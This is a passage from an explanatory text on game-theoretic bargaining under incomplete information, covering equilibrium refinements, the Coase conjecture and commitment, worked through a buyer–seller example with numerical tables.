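The parties are as optimistic as before, but they agree at once. Each expects to get everything at the end, and both know that their optimism would block any deal until then, so waiting is worth little. Yildiz proves more generally that parties whose beliefs do not change during the talks agree immediately if their optimism will last long enough. With a discount factor of 0.8, optimism that lasts through the first six stages is enough.

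Delay occurs again if the parties learn, as in Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), where they revise their beliefs about who will make the offers as they watch who does. Suppose each begins by expecting to make two-thirds of the offers, and is as sure of this as if it had already seen six offers. Each side's own estimate of its chance of making the next offer, added to the other's, gives 4/3 at the start and 7/6 after six stages. Each side may prefer to wait, expecting events to change the other's mind. Both can calculate the settlement date at the outset, and they never agree before it. In models where delay comes from hidden information, by contrast, there is some chance of immediate agreement.

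For any speed of learning, sufficiently patient parties can delay agreement for an arbitrarily long time, but with a discount factor of 0.8 they agree at once, whatever their initial beliefs. So in these models, dropping the common prior does not by itself overturn Rubinstein's result that bargainers agree immediately. But Yildiz deliberately leaves out private information, so the result does not show what would happen if a buyer and seller had different priors about a hidden reservation price.

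### What is still left to solve

Harsanyi called the equivalent game "only a partial answer", because someone still has to define a solution to it and then find one. Bonanno shows how much can remain unresolved with a small buyer–seller game in which each party's reservation price is either 1 or 2. Each party knows its own price and considers the two possible values of the other's equally likely.

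The buyer offers 1 or 2, and an offer of 2 closes the deal. If the buyer offers 1, the seller can accept or ask for 2, and the buyer then accepts or ends the talks. A buyer who accepts 2 after offering 1 also suffers a small loss from hurt feelings, so it always refuses.

The parties can gain from trading only if the buyer's reservation price is 2 and the seller's is 1, which has a probability of one quarter. Even when Bonanno requires every choice to be sensible given the player's beliefs, the game has three equilibria. In one, this buyer and seller trade at 1 and the buyer gets the whole gain. In another, they trade at 2 and the seller gets all of it. In the third, the buyer offers 1, the seller asks for 2, and they do not trade.

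Subgame perfect equilibrium, which ruled out the bluffs in Rubinstein's game, is much less help after the transformation. A subgame has to start at a single position that the player moving there can identify, and it cannot cut through an information set. The low type knows exactly where it is when it names its price, but no subgame can start there, because the buyer's next position is in the same information set as a position on the high type's branch. The same is true after every later offer, so the only subgame of this endless game is the whole game. Even if a very low asking price convinced the buyer that it faced a low type, the two positions would still be in the same information set.

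Subgame perfection then requires no more than Nash equilibrium does, so it no longer rules out empty threats. If both types of seller insist on 700 and the buyer refuses to pay more, their plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium, although their threats are no more believable than when the buyer knew the seller's reservation price. The same is true of any price from 500 to 800.

Ordinary backward induction also fails when bargaining has a deadline. Suppose the buyer makes the final offer. Offering 500 gains it 300 for certain, while offering 300 gains it 500 if the seller is a low type and nothing otherwise. The lower offer is better if the buyer believes the probability of a low type is above 0.6. That belief is the buyer's posterior after the seller has refused earlier offers, so the final stage cannot be solved separately from the earlier ones.

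Suppose q is 0.7 and the seller has refused an earlier offer. If a low type would have accepted that offer and a high type would not, the buyer now knows that it faces a high type and offers 500. If neither type would have accepted, the buyer learns nothing from the refusal, so q is still 0.7 and the buyer offers 300. But whether a low type would accept the earlier offer depends on whether it expects 300 or 500 at the last stage. Neither the last stage nor the earlier ones can be solved first, so a solution has to determine the offers and the buyer's beliefs together.

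## How the buyer's beliefs enter the solution

When the buyer does not know the seller's reservation price, its best reply depends partly on its beliefs about that price. Game theorists therefore include those beliefs in the solution, along with the pair of strategies that would be enough if both reservation prices were known.

An assessment consists of a strategy for each party and a belief for every information set, which assigns a probability to each position in that set. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* gives two conditions for an assessment. Sequential rationality requires every player to choose the best action at every information set, given the player's beliefs there and the strategies that follow. Consistency requires the beliefs to fit the strategies.

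Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced sequential rationality in *Sequential Equilibria* and applied it even to information sets that the players never expect to reach. It rules out bluffs that subgame perfection allows after the Harsanyi transformation. For example, suppose both seller types insist on 700 and the buyer offers 690. Each type would gain more by accepting than by selling at 700 a stage later, so the threat to refuse is not sequentially rational.

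### Bayes' rule and the moves it cannot explain

Bayes' rule supplies the belief after any move that the strategies allow for. If the low type makes the observed move with probability a, and the high type makes it with probability b, the buyer's posterior for the low type is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose q, the buyer's prior probability that the seller is a low type, is 0.7, and the buyer makes an offer that a low type refuses half the time and a high type always refuses. After a refusal, the posterior probability of a low type is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.3), or about 0.54. Only the seller's moves can change this probability. Lecture notes from Ohio State University summarize the principle as "You can't signal what you don't know", since the buyer's own offers give no information about the seller's reservation price.

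The formula is undefined if neither type's strategy includes the move, because a and b are then both zero and the result is zero divided by zero. The buyer still has to respond, so the modeller must choose an off-path belief as part of the assessment.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an assessment that is sequentially rational and follows Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Milchtaich calls the concept "somewhat nebulous", because authors differ over what else to require of off-path beliefs. Kreps and Wilson's version, sequential equilibrium, requires these beliefs to be the limit of posteriors from a game in which players occasionally tremble and make moves they did not intend. The trembles give every move a positive probability, so Bayes' rule always applies, and the limit is taken as they shrink to zero.

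Bonanno finds this demand hard to verify in practice and hard to interpret. Kreps and Wilson claimed that any belief meeting it could be explained by some other strategies the players might have been following, but Kreps and Ramey (1987) corrected that claim in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*.

When a seller with two types names an unexpected price, sequential equilibrium allows every belief that perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows, because some pattern of trembles justifies any belief. Suppose q is 0.5. If low types tremble towards that price as often as high types do, the posterior probability of a low type stays at 0.5. If they do so three times as often, it is 0.75. If high types tremble far less often than low types, it approaches 1.

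### What a refusal reveals

A low type loses more from delay than a high type because it gains more from a sale. Suppose the buyer offers 550 and the seller expects to get 570 one stage later if it refuses. A low type gains 250 now or 216 by waiting, so it accepts. A high type gains 50 now or 56 by waiting, so it refuses. To refuse 550, the low type would need to expect at least 612.50 one stage later, and the high type only 562.50.

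The pattern does not depend on these numbers. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, gives a short proof for a hidden buyer's value, which also works when the seller has the secret:

1. Let L and H be the gains that the low and high types expect at the next stage if they refuse the current offer.
2. After refusing, a high type could copy everything a low type would do. The buyer could not tell the difference, so the high type would get the same prices, each worth 200 less to it. Therefore H is at least L − 200.
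3. Suppose a high type is willing to accept a price p. Then p − 500 is at least 0.8H.
4. A low type gains p − 300 from the same price, which is at least 0.8H + 200. That is more than 0.8 × (H + 200), which in turn is at least 0.8L.

If a seller with a high reservation price would accept an offer with any positive probability, a seller with a low one accepts it for certain. A refusal therefore either raises the probability the buyer assigns to the high reservation price or leaves it unchanged. When there are many possible reservation prices, each informative refusal rules out the lowest of those remaining. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Cramton (1984) finds the same order of agreement in a model where both sides have private information. The bargainers with the most to gain are the most impatient, so they settle first.

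The result also greatly reduces computation. *Bilateral bargaining with one-sided uncertain reserve prices* (An, Gatti and Lesser, 2012) uses a computer to search for equilibria when the seller does not know the buyer's reservation price. With nine buyer types, there are 512 ways to choose which types refuse an offer, but at most nine can be part of an equilibrium, because the types that refuse must be those with the least to gain.

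In alternating offers, a refusal comes with a counter-offer, which gives the buyer separate evidence about the seller's type. The buyer whose posterior fell from 0.7 to 0.54 might next receive a counter-offer of 400. A high type would never want to sell at that price, so the buyer would conclude that it faced a low type.

### A two-stage game, solved from the end

The smallest game in which the buyer's beliefs matter has two stages. The seller asks a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. If the buyer refuses, it makes a final offer, which the seller accepts or refuses, and the talks end. If the buyer knew the seller's type, a low type would ask 400 and a high type 560, and the buyer would accept either price.

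As in the earlier example with a deadline, the buyer's final offer should be 300 if its posterior probability that the seller is the low type is above 0.6, and 500 if it is below. Offering 300 gains the buyer 500 times that probability on average, while offering 500 always gains it 300, so the two offers are equally good at exactly 0.6.

At stage one, refusing is worth 0.8 times what the buyer expects from its final offer. Accepting a price p is worth 800 − p. The highest price the buyer will accept therefore depends on what it believes after hearing that price:

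| Buyer's probability for the low type | Best final offer | Value of refusing, at stage one | Highest price the buyer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 240 | 560 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 240 | 560 |
| 0.6 | 300 or 500 | 240 | 560 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 280 | 520 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 320 | 480 |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 400 |

The buyer accepts 400 whatever it believes, which guarantees a low type a gain of 100. How much more the seller can get depends on what the buyer infers from the asking price, and that depends on which types ask which prices.

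### Equal odds: many prices, chosen by beliefs

Let the buyer's prior q be 0.5, and suppose both types of seller ask 540, which game theorists call pooling. The price gives the buyer no information about the seller's type, so the posterior stays at 0.5. The buyer accepts because accepting yields 260 and rejecting yields 240. A low type gains 240 and a high type gains 40.

Whether 540 is an equilibrium price depends on what the buyer would infer from any other price. Suppose it would take any other price as proof that the seller is a low type. It would then refuse to pay more than 400 and would offer 300 at the last stage. A seller of either type who asked 550 would gain nothing. A low type who asked 400 would gain 100 instead of the 240 it gains at 540. So both types ask 540, and the buyer never acts on this belief.

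The same reasoning supports any price from 500 to 560. Below 500 a high type would lose money, and above 560 the buyer would refuse. Here are the gains at the two ends of the range:

| Price that both types ask | Low type's gain | High type's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| 560 | 260 | 60 | 240 |

The hidden reservation price, the discount factor and the prior are the same in both rows, which differ only in how the buyer reacts to prices that nobody asks. If an unexpected price left the buyer's belief at 0.5, the buyer would accept 560, both seller types would know it, and no lower price could last. The price holds at 500 only if the buyer believes that an unexpected 510 comes from a low type with a probability of at least 0.725.

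This belief is hard to justify, since a high type has as much reason as a low type to try for 10 more, but neither equilibrium concept excludes it. Other equilibria include a delay that benefits no one. Both types ask 700, the buyer refuses, and they trade at 500 a stage later. Neither type asks for less at first, for fear of looking like a low type. An earlier paper by An, Gatti and Lesser, *Bilateral Bargaining with One-Sided Two-Type Uncertainty*, leaves equilibria of this kind out of its search because trading at once can make some of the parties better off and none worse off.

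Longer games have the same problem. Binmore and colleagues write that the set of sequential equilibria in bargaining with incomplete information is "typically enormously large", and they attribute this to the freedom to choose beliefs after a deviation. They call the suspicious beliefs used above "optimistic", because the uninformed party always assumes it has met the opponent it would most like to face. Since any party that deviates is treated as weak, almost any course of play can be supported as an equilibrium. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015) recall that economists had hoped private information would explain delay, but the early papers revealed a "vast multiplicity" of equilibria. Theorists have since proposed rules for excluding unreasonable off-path beliefs, though they disagree about which rules to use.

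### When a low type is very likely

As q rises above 0.6, the range of pooling prices shrinks. At 0.7 it runs only from 500 to 520, and above 0.75 it is empty. At a prior of 0.8, if both types ask the same price, the buyer would pay at most 480, and a high type would not sell for that. Pooling on a price that the buyer refuses also fails, because the buyer would then offer 300, leaving a low type with nothing when it could have gained 100 by asking 400.

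Separating, in which each type asks a different price, also fails. A price that only a high type asks would convince the buyer that the seller's reservation price is 500. The buyer would then either accept that price or refuse it and offer 500. A low type could copy the high type and gain at least 0.8 × 200 = 160, compared with 100 if it revealed itself. Separating therefore fails for any q, including equal odds. It would work if the two types' reservation prices were closer together. If the high type's were 410, for example, a low type would gain only 88 by copying, so it would rather ask 400 at once and gain 100.

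In equilibrium, a low-type seller must choose at random whether to copy the high type. If low types always copied, the buyer would be too suspicious to pay the high type's price, and if they never did, the buyer would be so trusting that every low type would gain by copying. Each party's probabilities must make the other party indifferent between the actions over which it randomizes.

Suppose a high type asks 560, and a low type asks 560 with probability x and 400 otherwise. The buyer is willing both to accept 560 and to refuse it only if its posterior after hearing 560 is at most 0.6. If it sometimes offers 300 after refusing, the posterior must also be at least 0.6. So

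0.8x / (0.8x + 0.2) = 0.6

which gives x = 0.375. A low type therefore asks 400 with probability 0.625.

Now suppose the buyer accepts 560 with probability y and offers 300 whenever it refuses. A low type that asks 560 gains 260 if the buyer accepts and nothing otherwise. It is indifferent between this and a sure gain of 100 when 260y = 100, so y is 5/13, or about 38 percent. The buyer takes any other price above 400 as a sign of a low type and refuses it, so neither type has a better price to ask.

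| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| A low type asks 400 and the buyer accepts | 50.0% |
| The seller asks 560 and the buyer accepts | 19.2% |
| The buyer refuses 560, and a low type takes 300 at stage two | 18.5% |
| The buyer refuses 560, and a high type turns down 300 | 12.3% |

Trade fails about 12 percent of the time, even though both parties know throughout that the good is always worth at least 300 more to the buyer than to the seller. Every failure involves a high-type seller, who is telling the truth when it asks for more than 500 but ends without a sale eight times out of thirteen.

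The low type gains 100 on average here, the same as if the buyer knew its type. The high type's average gain falls from 60 to about 23, because it cannot prove that it is not a low type. The buyer's average gain falls from 368 to 320. When the types pool at equal odds, however, the price is 560 and a low type gains 260 instead of 100, with the extra 160 coming entirely from the buyer.

Even at a prior of 0.8, the equilibrium is not unique. In one equilibrium, the buyer always refuses 560 and then offers 500 with probability 5/8, which is also worth 100 to a low type, and trade fails 7.5 percent of the time. In another, a high type asks 500, a low type copies it three times out of four, and the buyer accepts half the time. Trade fails 10 percent of the time in that case. Off-path beliefs again determine whether a high type can ask 560 or has to settle for 500.

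The same mixture appears in a well-known game that MIT OpenCourseWare solves in the same way. A bully watches a stranger order breakfast and wants to fight only if the stranger is weak. Strong strangers prefer beer, and weak ones prefer quiche but would rather order beer than fight. If 80 percent of strangers are weak, neither pooling nor separating is an equilibrium. Weak strangers order beer a quarter of the time, so a beer drinker is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the bully fights beer drinkers half the time.

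An and colleagues repeat a common complaint that it is implausible for negotiators to choose their prices at random, and they look only for equilibria without random choices. Their two-type paper includes a case where no such equilibrium exists. The buyer's reservation price is 100 with probability 0.7 and 30 otherwise, the seller's is 10, and the discount factor is 0.6. Such cases seem to be rare. In the simulations for the 2012 paper, with up to nine types and deadlines of up to 14 periods, 99.7 percent of the games had at least one equilibrium without random choices. That figure depends on which games they simulated, and it does not cover bargaining without a deadline. The 0.625 in the running example can also be read as the share of low-type sellers who ask 400 while the rest ask 560, so that no individual seller has to choose at random.

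### Working backward over stages and beliefs

The buyer must update its belief after hearing the seller's price. Suppose it instead kept its prior throughout. At q = 0.8, its best final offer would be 300, so it would accept a price of up to 480 at stage one. A low type would ask 480, and a high type would ask for more and fail to sell. The price would therefore reveal the seller's type, contradicting the buyer's unchanged belief. A buyer who hears 480 should refuse it and offer 300, which is worth 400 to the buyer, compared with 320 from accepting. After a higher price, the buyer should offer 500. A low type would then do better by asking for more as well.

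An and colleagues find this mistake in earlier algorithms for automated negotiators. Those algorithms worked back from the deadline using the initial beliefs, then fitted a system of beliefs to the resulting strategies. They ignored the possibility that a party might depart from its strategy to change what the other side believes.

Backward induction still works if one solves each stage for every belief the buyer might hold there. The table of highest acceptable prices does this for the last stage, however the buyer came to its belief. At stage one, the solver proposes a strategy for each seller type, uses Bayes' rule to find the beliefs those strategies would produce, looks up the buyer's reply to each belief, and checks that neither type would gain by deviating. If the check fails, the solver tries other strategies, so it finds the beliefs and strategies together.

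Whether the buyer types should pool or separate depends on the stage as well as the belief. In the two-type paper's main example, the seller assigns probability 0.7 to the buyer having the higher of two reservation prices. With this belief, the two types can separate at the start if the deadline is at period two, but not if it is at period four. With the later deadline, they can pool at the start and separate two periods later, or pool throughout.

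If one player has two possible types and no one chooses at random, the opponent can hold only three beliefs after expected moves: the prior, certainty of one type, or certainty of the other. This keeps the search manageable. The 2012 algorithm searches forward through the possible beliefs and backward through the offers. It took under 30 seconds on average, although the work grows exponentially with the length of the bargaining. If players can choose at random, the posterior can be any number from 0 to 1. Graf, Engesser and Nebel, in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, handle that case for finite games by writing sequential rationality and consistency as one system of polynomial equations and inequalities and solving for strategies and beliefs together. The equations for x and y above are a small system of this kind.

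Two-stage games have been a standard test for such methods since Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, solved one using perfect Bayesian equilibrium. According to Cramton, they described every sequential equilibrium of their game and concluded that few, if any, general rules connect the parties' circumstances to the outcome. In some cases a player even does better by being less patient, which never happens in Rubinstein's game.

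## When only the buyer makes offers

Most of the equilibria in the last section exist because the seller names prices, and the buyer can believe almost anything after an unexpected price. To avoid this problem, several theorists in the early 1980s let only the uninformed party make offers. According to Cramton, *A Multistage Model of Bargaining* (Sobel and Takahashi, 1983) avoided the complications of strategic communication this way.

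The buyer makes a bid at every stage, and the seller can only accept or refuse it. The seller therefore cannot signal, meaning reveal or disguise its type through its own offers. The buyer can still screen the types by making offers that some accept and others refuse. A low type can pose as a high type only by refusing, and a refusal never raises the probability the buyer assigns to the low type.

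In nearly all of this literature, an uninformed seller makes offers to a buyer whose reservation price is hidden. The results below reverse these roles to fit the running example, so a seller who gradually lowers its price becomes a buyer who gradually raises its bid. The buyer's prior q is 0.8 unless stated otherwise, and the discount factor is still 0.8.

### One bid, then several

A buyer that knew the seller's type would bid exactly the seller's reservation price and gain 460 on average. A buyer that does not know the type and can make only one bid should offer 300, because the probability it assigns to the low type, 0.8, is above 0.6. Its expected gain is then 0.8 × 500 = 400.

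Suppose the buyer can make a second bid if the seller refuses the first. The buyer would like to bid 300 and have every low type accept. But then the buyer would conclude from a refusal that the seller was a high type, and would raise its bid to 500. A low type could therefore refuse, sell for 500 one stage later and gain the equivalent of 160, whereas accepting 300 would gain it nothing.

So some low types have to refuse. Suppose 80 of 100 sellers are low types and 20 are high types. If 50 low types accept 300, then 30 low types and 20 high types refuse, and the buyer's probability that a remaining seller is a low type falls to 0.6. At that probability, a final bid of 300 is as good for the buyer as one of 500. The buyer bids 300 again, and the other 30 low types accept. If fewer than 50 accepted the first bid, the buyer could offer slightly more than 300 and win exactly 50. The buyer expects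 0.5 × 500 from the first bid and 0.8 × 0.3 × 500 from the second, a total of 370, which is 30 less than if it could bid only once.

Further bids cost it more:

| Bids allowed | What the buyer bids | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 400.00 |
| 2 | 300, then 300 again | 370.00 |
| 3 | 300 each time | 327.25 |
| 4 or more | 460, then 500 | 320.00 |

If the buyer can make three bids, only about 39 percent of low types accept the first one. With four bids, only about 6 percent would accept the first, and a buyer that opened at 300 could expect only 266. The buyer does better by bidding 460, which low types accept immediately, and then 500. These bids stay the same if the limit is higher than four or if there is no limit.

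### Starting from a belief instead of a last stage

The game with no limit on the number of rounds has no last stage, but the buyer can reach beliefs that will certainly lead it to end the bargaining. Backward induction can start from those beliefs.

Suppose the buyer believes the seller is the low type with probability below 0.6. The buyer can gain 300 by bidding 500, which either type will accept because neither can expect a higher bid later. If the buyer planned to bid 520, for example, a high type would accept 516 one stage earlier, so the buyer would have no reason to bid 520. The same argument applies to any bid above 500.

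The buyer also cannot gain more than 300. It can do no better than a buyer who could commit in advance to a whole series of bids, and the economist Nancy Stokey showed in 1979, for a seller, that the best such series is a single unchanging price. Bidding 300 forever gains the buyer 500 times the probability it assigns to the low type, which is less than 300 when that probability is below 0.6. The buyer therefore gains exactly 300, so it must bid 500 at once.

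Now suppose the probability is somewhat above 0.6. If every low type accepts the current bid, the next one will be 500. Waiting for it is worth 0.8 × 200 = 160 to a low type, so a low type accepts 460. The buyer then gains 340 if the seller is a low type, and 300 one stage late if it is a high type. With a probability of p for the low type, it expects

340p + 0.8 × 300 × (1 − p) = 240 + 100p

This is more than 300 whenever p is above 0.6, and at 0.8 it is 320.

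The buyer could also start one step lower. A low type that expects 460 at the next stage gains the equivalent of 0.8 × 160 = 128 by waiting, so it is willing to accept 428. Not all low types can accept that bid, however, because the buyer would then go straight to 500, and waiting would be worth 160. They accept only until the buyer's probability has fallen to 0.6. At a prior of 0.9, that means 75 of the 90 low types in every 100 sellers. The other 15 accept 460 one stage later, and the 10 high types accept 500 one stage after that. The buyer expects

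0.75 × 372 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 340 + 0.64 × 0.1 × 300 = 339

compared with 330 from opening at 460. For a general p, opening at 428 is worth 42 + 330p. Setting this equal to 240 + 100p gives p = 198/230, or about 0.861. Above that probability the buyer should open at 428, and below it at 460. Repeating the step produces the rest of the solution:

| Buyer's probability for the low type | Successive bids | Example: expected gain |
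|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 500 | 300.00 at 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.861 | 460, 500 | 320.00 at 0.8 |
| 0.861 to 0.961 | 428, 460, 500 | 339.00 at 0.9 |
| 0.961 to 0.991 | 402.40, 428, 460, 500 | 377.95 at 0.98 |

The reasoning is not circular, because each row uses only the rows above it and refusals only move the buyer up the table. Any probability below 1 falls in some row after a finite number of steps. This is ordinary backward induction, with the buyer's belief in place of the number of stages left. In a 2000 survey, Cramton, Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere call it "backward induction on the state", and their formulas for the two-type case produce the same bids and cut-offs.

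In this equilibrium, the buyer randomizes only after a mistake. Suppose it opens at 450 instead of 460 when q is 0.8. If every low type accepted, the next bid would be 500, and a low type would do better to wait. If every low type refused, the next bid would be 460, and a low type would do better to accept 450. So 50 of every 80 low types accept, which lowers the buyer's probability to 0.6, and the buyer then bids 500 with probability 11/16 and 460 otherwise. This makes waiting worth exactly 150 to a low type, the same as accepting 450. The buyer does not open at 450 because its expected payoff would be only 295. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, show that a similar example, in which half the consumers value a product at 3 and half at 1, has no equilibrium without such randomization.

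Because the buyer cannot commit to a single bid, the low type gains 160 instead of nothing, and trade is more efficient. With a single bid of 300, the buyer never trades with a high type, so a surplus of 300 is lost a fifth of the time. When it bids 460 and then 500, it always trades, and the only loss is a one-stage delay with a high type, which reduces the expected surplus by 12.

### What holds for other distributions of reservation prices

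The two-type solution depends on trade being certain to be worthwhile. Both parties know the surplus is at least 300, whatever the seller's type. Economists call this the "gap" case because the buyer's reservation price is above the highest one the seller could have.

Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985) proved in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information* that, if the distribution of the hidden reservation price is smooth enough, an equilibrium exists in the gap case and the equilibrium path is unique except in borderline cases. In the running example, a prior of exactly 0.861 would be a borderline case, because the buyer would be indifferent between opening at 428 and at 460.

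Gul and colleagues dropped most of the smoothness requirement. In mirrored form, their condition is that the chance of the seller's reservation price lying within a small distance of the top of its range must be at least proportional to that distance. A two-type distribution satisfies this because the high type has positive probability. Under this condition, the buyer's bids rise in a predetermined sequence, and the parties trade after a finite number of bids. Gul and colleagues also showed that the buyer does not randomize along the way, which the earlier proof had left open.

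Gul and colleagues studied a monopolist selling to a large number of consumers, but the mathematics is the same as in bargaining. If the monopolist knows that a fifth of its customers value the product at 1, the corresponding bargainer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other side does. Customers who have not yet bought correspond to types that would have refused every offer so far. The two problems match only if nobody in the market reacts to what a single consumer does. Without this assumption, Gul and colleagues found an additional equilibrium for the monopolist that has no counterpart in bargaining.

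### The Coase conjecture

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase considered a monopolist selling a durable good. Wolitzky illustrates Coase's argument with a government selling federal land. Once the government has sold to everyone willing to pay the monopoly price, it is tempted to cut the price for those who remain. Buyers foresee this and wait, so the government cannot charge the monopoly price. Coase conjectured that a monopolist able to change its price very quickly would lose its monopoly power altogether.

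The mirrored conjecture is that the buyer's opening bid approaches the seller's highest possible reservation price as the stages get shorter. In the running example, with a prior of 0.8 that the seller is the low type and a discount factor of d, the buyer bids 300 + 200d and then 500, and expects to gain 400 − 100d. At a discount factor of 0.5, it opens at 400 and expects 350. At 0.99, it opens at 498 and expects 301. A low type that can expect 500 almost immediately will not take much less, so the buyer bids nearly as much as it would if the seller were certain to be the high type.

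More patient buyers make more bids, but the survey shows that in the two-type case the number has an upper limit that does not depend on the discount factor. Even a buyer that can bid every minute therefore does not start at 300 and raise its bid a little at a time, paying each type hardly more than necessary. With a prior of 0.8, the buyer never makes more than two bids. With a prior of 0.98, it makes four bids at a discount factor of 0.8, opening at 402.40, and five at 0.99, opening at 492.12. It never makes more than five at that prior, and five bids in quick succession cause almost no delay.

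This result depends on the buyer and seller being equally patient. The buyer's position improves if only the buyer becomes more patient, but the buyer loses its bargaining power if only the seller does, even when the time between bids stays the same.

The conjecture makes long disputes hard to explain. In their survey, Cramton and his coauthors apply it to strikes, treating the union as a seller of labour that does not know how much the firm can afford. Strikes in the United States lasted about 40 days on average, but a union that could revise its demand every day should have settled much sooner. Oliver Hart suggested in 1989 that strikes may last because they cost both sides little at first and much more later, for example once the firm's stocks run out.

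### When trade may not be worthwhile

Now suppose the seller's reservation price could be anything from 300 to 800, with every value equally likely. The buyer still values the good at 800, so the surplus can be arbitrarily small. This is the "no-gap" case, which Sobel and Takahashi solved for a uniform distribution of reservation prices.

The buyer's bid always leaves it the same fraction of the largest surplus still possible. If d is the discount factor, that fraction is

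√(1 − d) × (1 − √(1 − d)) / d

which is about 0.309 when d is 0.8. The largest surplus at the start is 500, so the buyer bids 800 − 0.309 × 500 = 645.49. Sellers with a reservation price below 454.51 accept. If the seller refuses, the largest possible surplus is 345.49, and the buyer bids 693.24. A seller with a reservation price of 454.51 gains 190.98 from the first bid and 238.73 from the second, which is also worth 190.98 after a stage's delay.

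The bids keep rising towards 800 but never reach it, because the buyer would gain nothing by bidding 800. There is therefore no final bid to work backwards from. The buyer expects to gain 77.25 from this series of bids. If it could commit to a single bid, it would offer 550, which half of all sellers would accept, and expect to gain 125.

More frequent bids again hurt the buyer. The survey gives figures for an interest rate of 10 percent a year. If the buyer bids weekly, its first bid leaves it 4.2 percent of the largest possible surplus, so that bid is 779. If the buyer bids daily, its first bid is about 792.

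Gul and colleagues proved the Coase conjecture for the no-gap case only for stationary strategies, in which the lowest bid each type will accept does not depend on earlier bids. Wolitzky gives the idea behind the proof. Suppose the buyer makes a great many bids in a short time and still expects a sizeable gain afterwards. The seller can accept only one bid, so at least one of these many bids must be very unlikely to succeed. If the buyer skipped that bid and went straight to the next, it would pay slightly more to the few sellers who would have accepted the skipped bid, but it would receive all its later gains one stage sooner. Skipping is worthwhile unless the buyer has almost nothing left to gain, in which case its bids must already be close to 800.

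Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, showed that when strategies need not be stationary, equilibria exist, as the time between offers shrinks, that give the party making the offers any payoff from zero up to what it could get by committing to one price. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games.

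Their construction uses the Coase outcome as a threat. Suppose d is 0.99 and the buyer opens at 550. At each later stage it raises its bid by a thousandth of the remaining distance to 800, so its second bid is 550.25. If it ever raises its bid faster, the seller expects it to follow Sobel and Takahashi's solution from then on. At every stage after the first, the buyer can expect about 7.6 percent of the largest surplus still possible if it keeps to the slow path and about 4.5 percent if it abandons it, so it keeps to the slow path. Its expected payoff is about 124, compared with 23 in Sobel and Takahashi's solution and 125 under full commitment.

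This cannot happen in the gap case, because the buyer's last bid and every bid before it are fixed. The two cases can still look almost identical. If the seller's reservation price were evenly spread between 300 and 799 instead of 300 and 800, the equilibrium would be unique and the buyer's gain would shrink to about 1 as bids became more frequent.

It is hard to say whether the gap or the no-gap case is more realistic. Gul and colleagues consider the no-gap case the relevant one for monopolies, because a firm will keep selling until it reaches customers who value the product at barely more than it costs to make. Even with strategies restricted to stationary ones, they find a continuum of equilibria in that case, all with the Coase property. The survey's authors think it would be wrong to assume away the non-stationary equilibria, since effects of this kind were a large part of why economists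 took up dynamic games.

### What the buyer lacks is commitment

At a prior of 0.8, the difference between 400 and 320 is what the buyer gains from being able to make a credible final offer of 300. Without that ability, the buyer would rather pay 500 than leave once the seller has refused. A low type knows this, so the buyer's early offers have to compete with its own later ones.

Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, give a short general proof that a party setting the terms never gains by being unable to commit. They study a seller who offers the same customer a fresh product every day, and they observe that a promise not to raise a price is easier to keep than a promise not to lower it. Phone and internet companies often make the first promise, but few firms make the second, because if the price is above what the customer would pay, both sides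 gain when the firm breaks its word. A buyer's promise never to raise its bid is hard to keep for the same reason.

The buyer may still gain commitment power if the seller has an outside option. Suppose either type of seller can leave the talks for a deal elsewhere that gains it 10. The buyer will never bid more than 510, so a high type that stays can gain at most 10, and only later. It therefore leaves at once, and any seller who stays must be a low type. The buyer can then bid 310, which a low type accepts, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 490 = 392. The small outside option restores nearly all of the buyer's commitment power because it removes the high types, for whom the buyer would have raised its bid. Wolitzky reports the general result, in which the party making the offers can charge the full monopoly price.

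A buyer with other sellers to turn to can do even better. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1987), in *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Outside Opportunities*, analyse a party that can drop one trading partner and start again with another. If each new seller has a 0.8 probability of being a low type, and switching takes no longer than making another bid, the buyer can offer 300 to one seller after another until someone accepts. Its threat to leave is credible because a new seller is a better prospect than one that has just refused. The buyer's expected payoff is 400/0.84, or about 476. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole also find that, for some distributions of reservation prices, there is a second equilibrium in which sellers expect the buyer to stay and so hold out for more, and the buyer never switches and offers the highest possible reservation price. When switching takes extra time, the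 buyer may bargain with one seller for a while before moving on.

Richer offers can have a similar effect. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li 2025) studies a data broker that negotiates with a producer whose costs are private. The broker immediately gets its full-commitment payoff if it can offer a menu of datasets at different prices, but a folk theorem holds if it can offer only one dataset at one price at a time. A buyer of a single indivisible good has fewer options to include in a menu.

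The Coase result also requires the buyer's valuation to be independent of the seller's type. In some used-car markets it is not, because sellers with high reservation prices tend to have better cars. Suppose the good is worth 400 to the buyer if the seller is a low type and 800 if the seller is a high type. If the probability of a low type is 0.8, the good is worth 480 on average, so the buyer would lose money by offering 500 straight away. A theorem by Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang, which the survey reproduces, shows that delay then remains however quickly the buyer can bid. When bids are very frequent, the parties trade immediately at 350 with probability 0.2. Otherwise they wait until discounting has removed three-quarters of the value of any gain, and then trade at 500.

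All of these results assume that the seller never makes an offer, but in an ordinary negotiation a seller can answer a bid of 460 with a counteroffer. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole warned in 1985 that such conclusions depend on the assumed rules, and that the theory did not explain why bargainers would adopt one set of rules over another.

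## When the informed seller also makes offers

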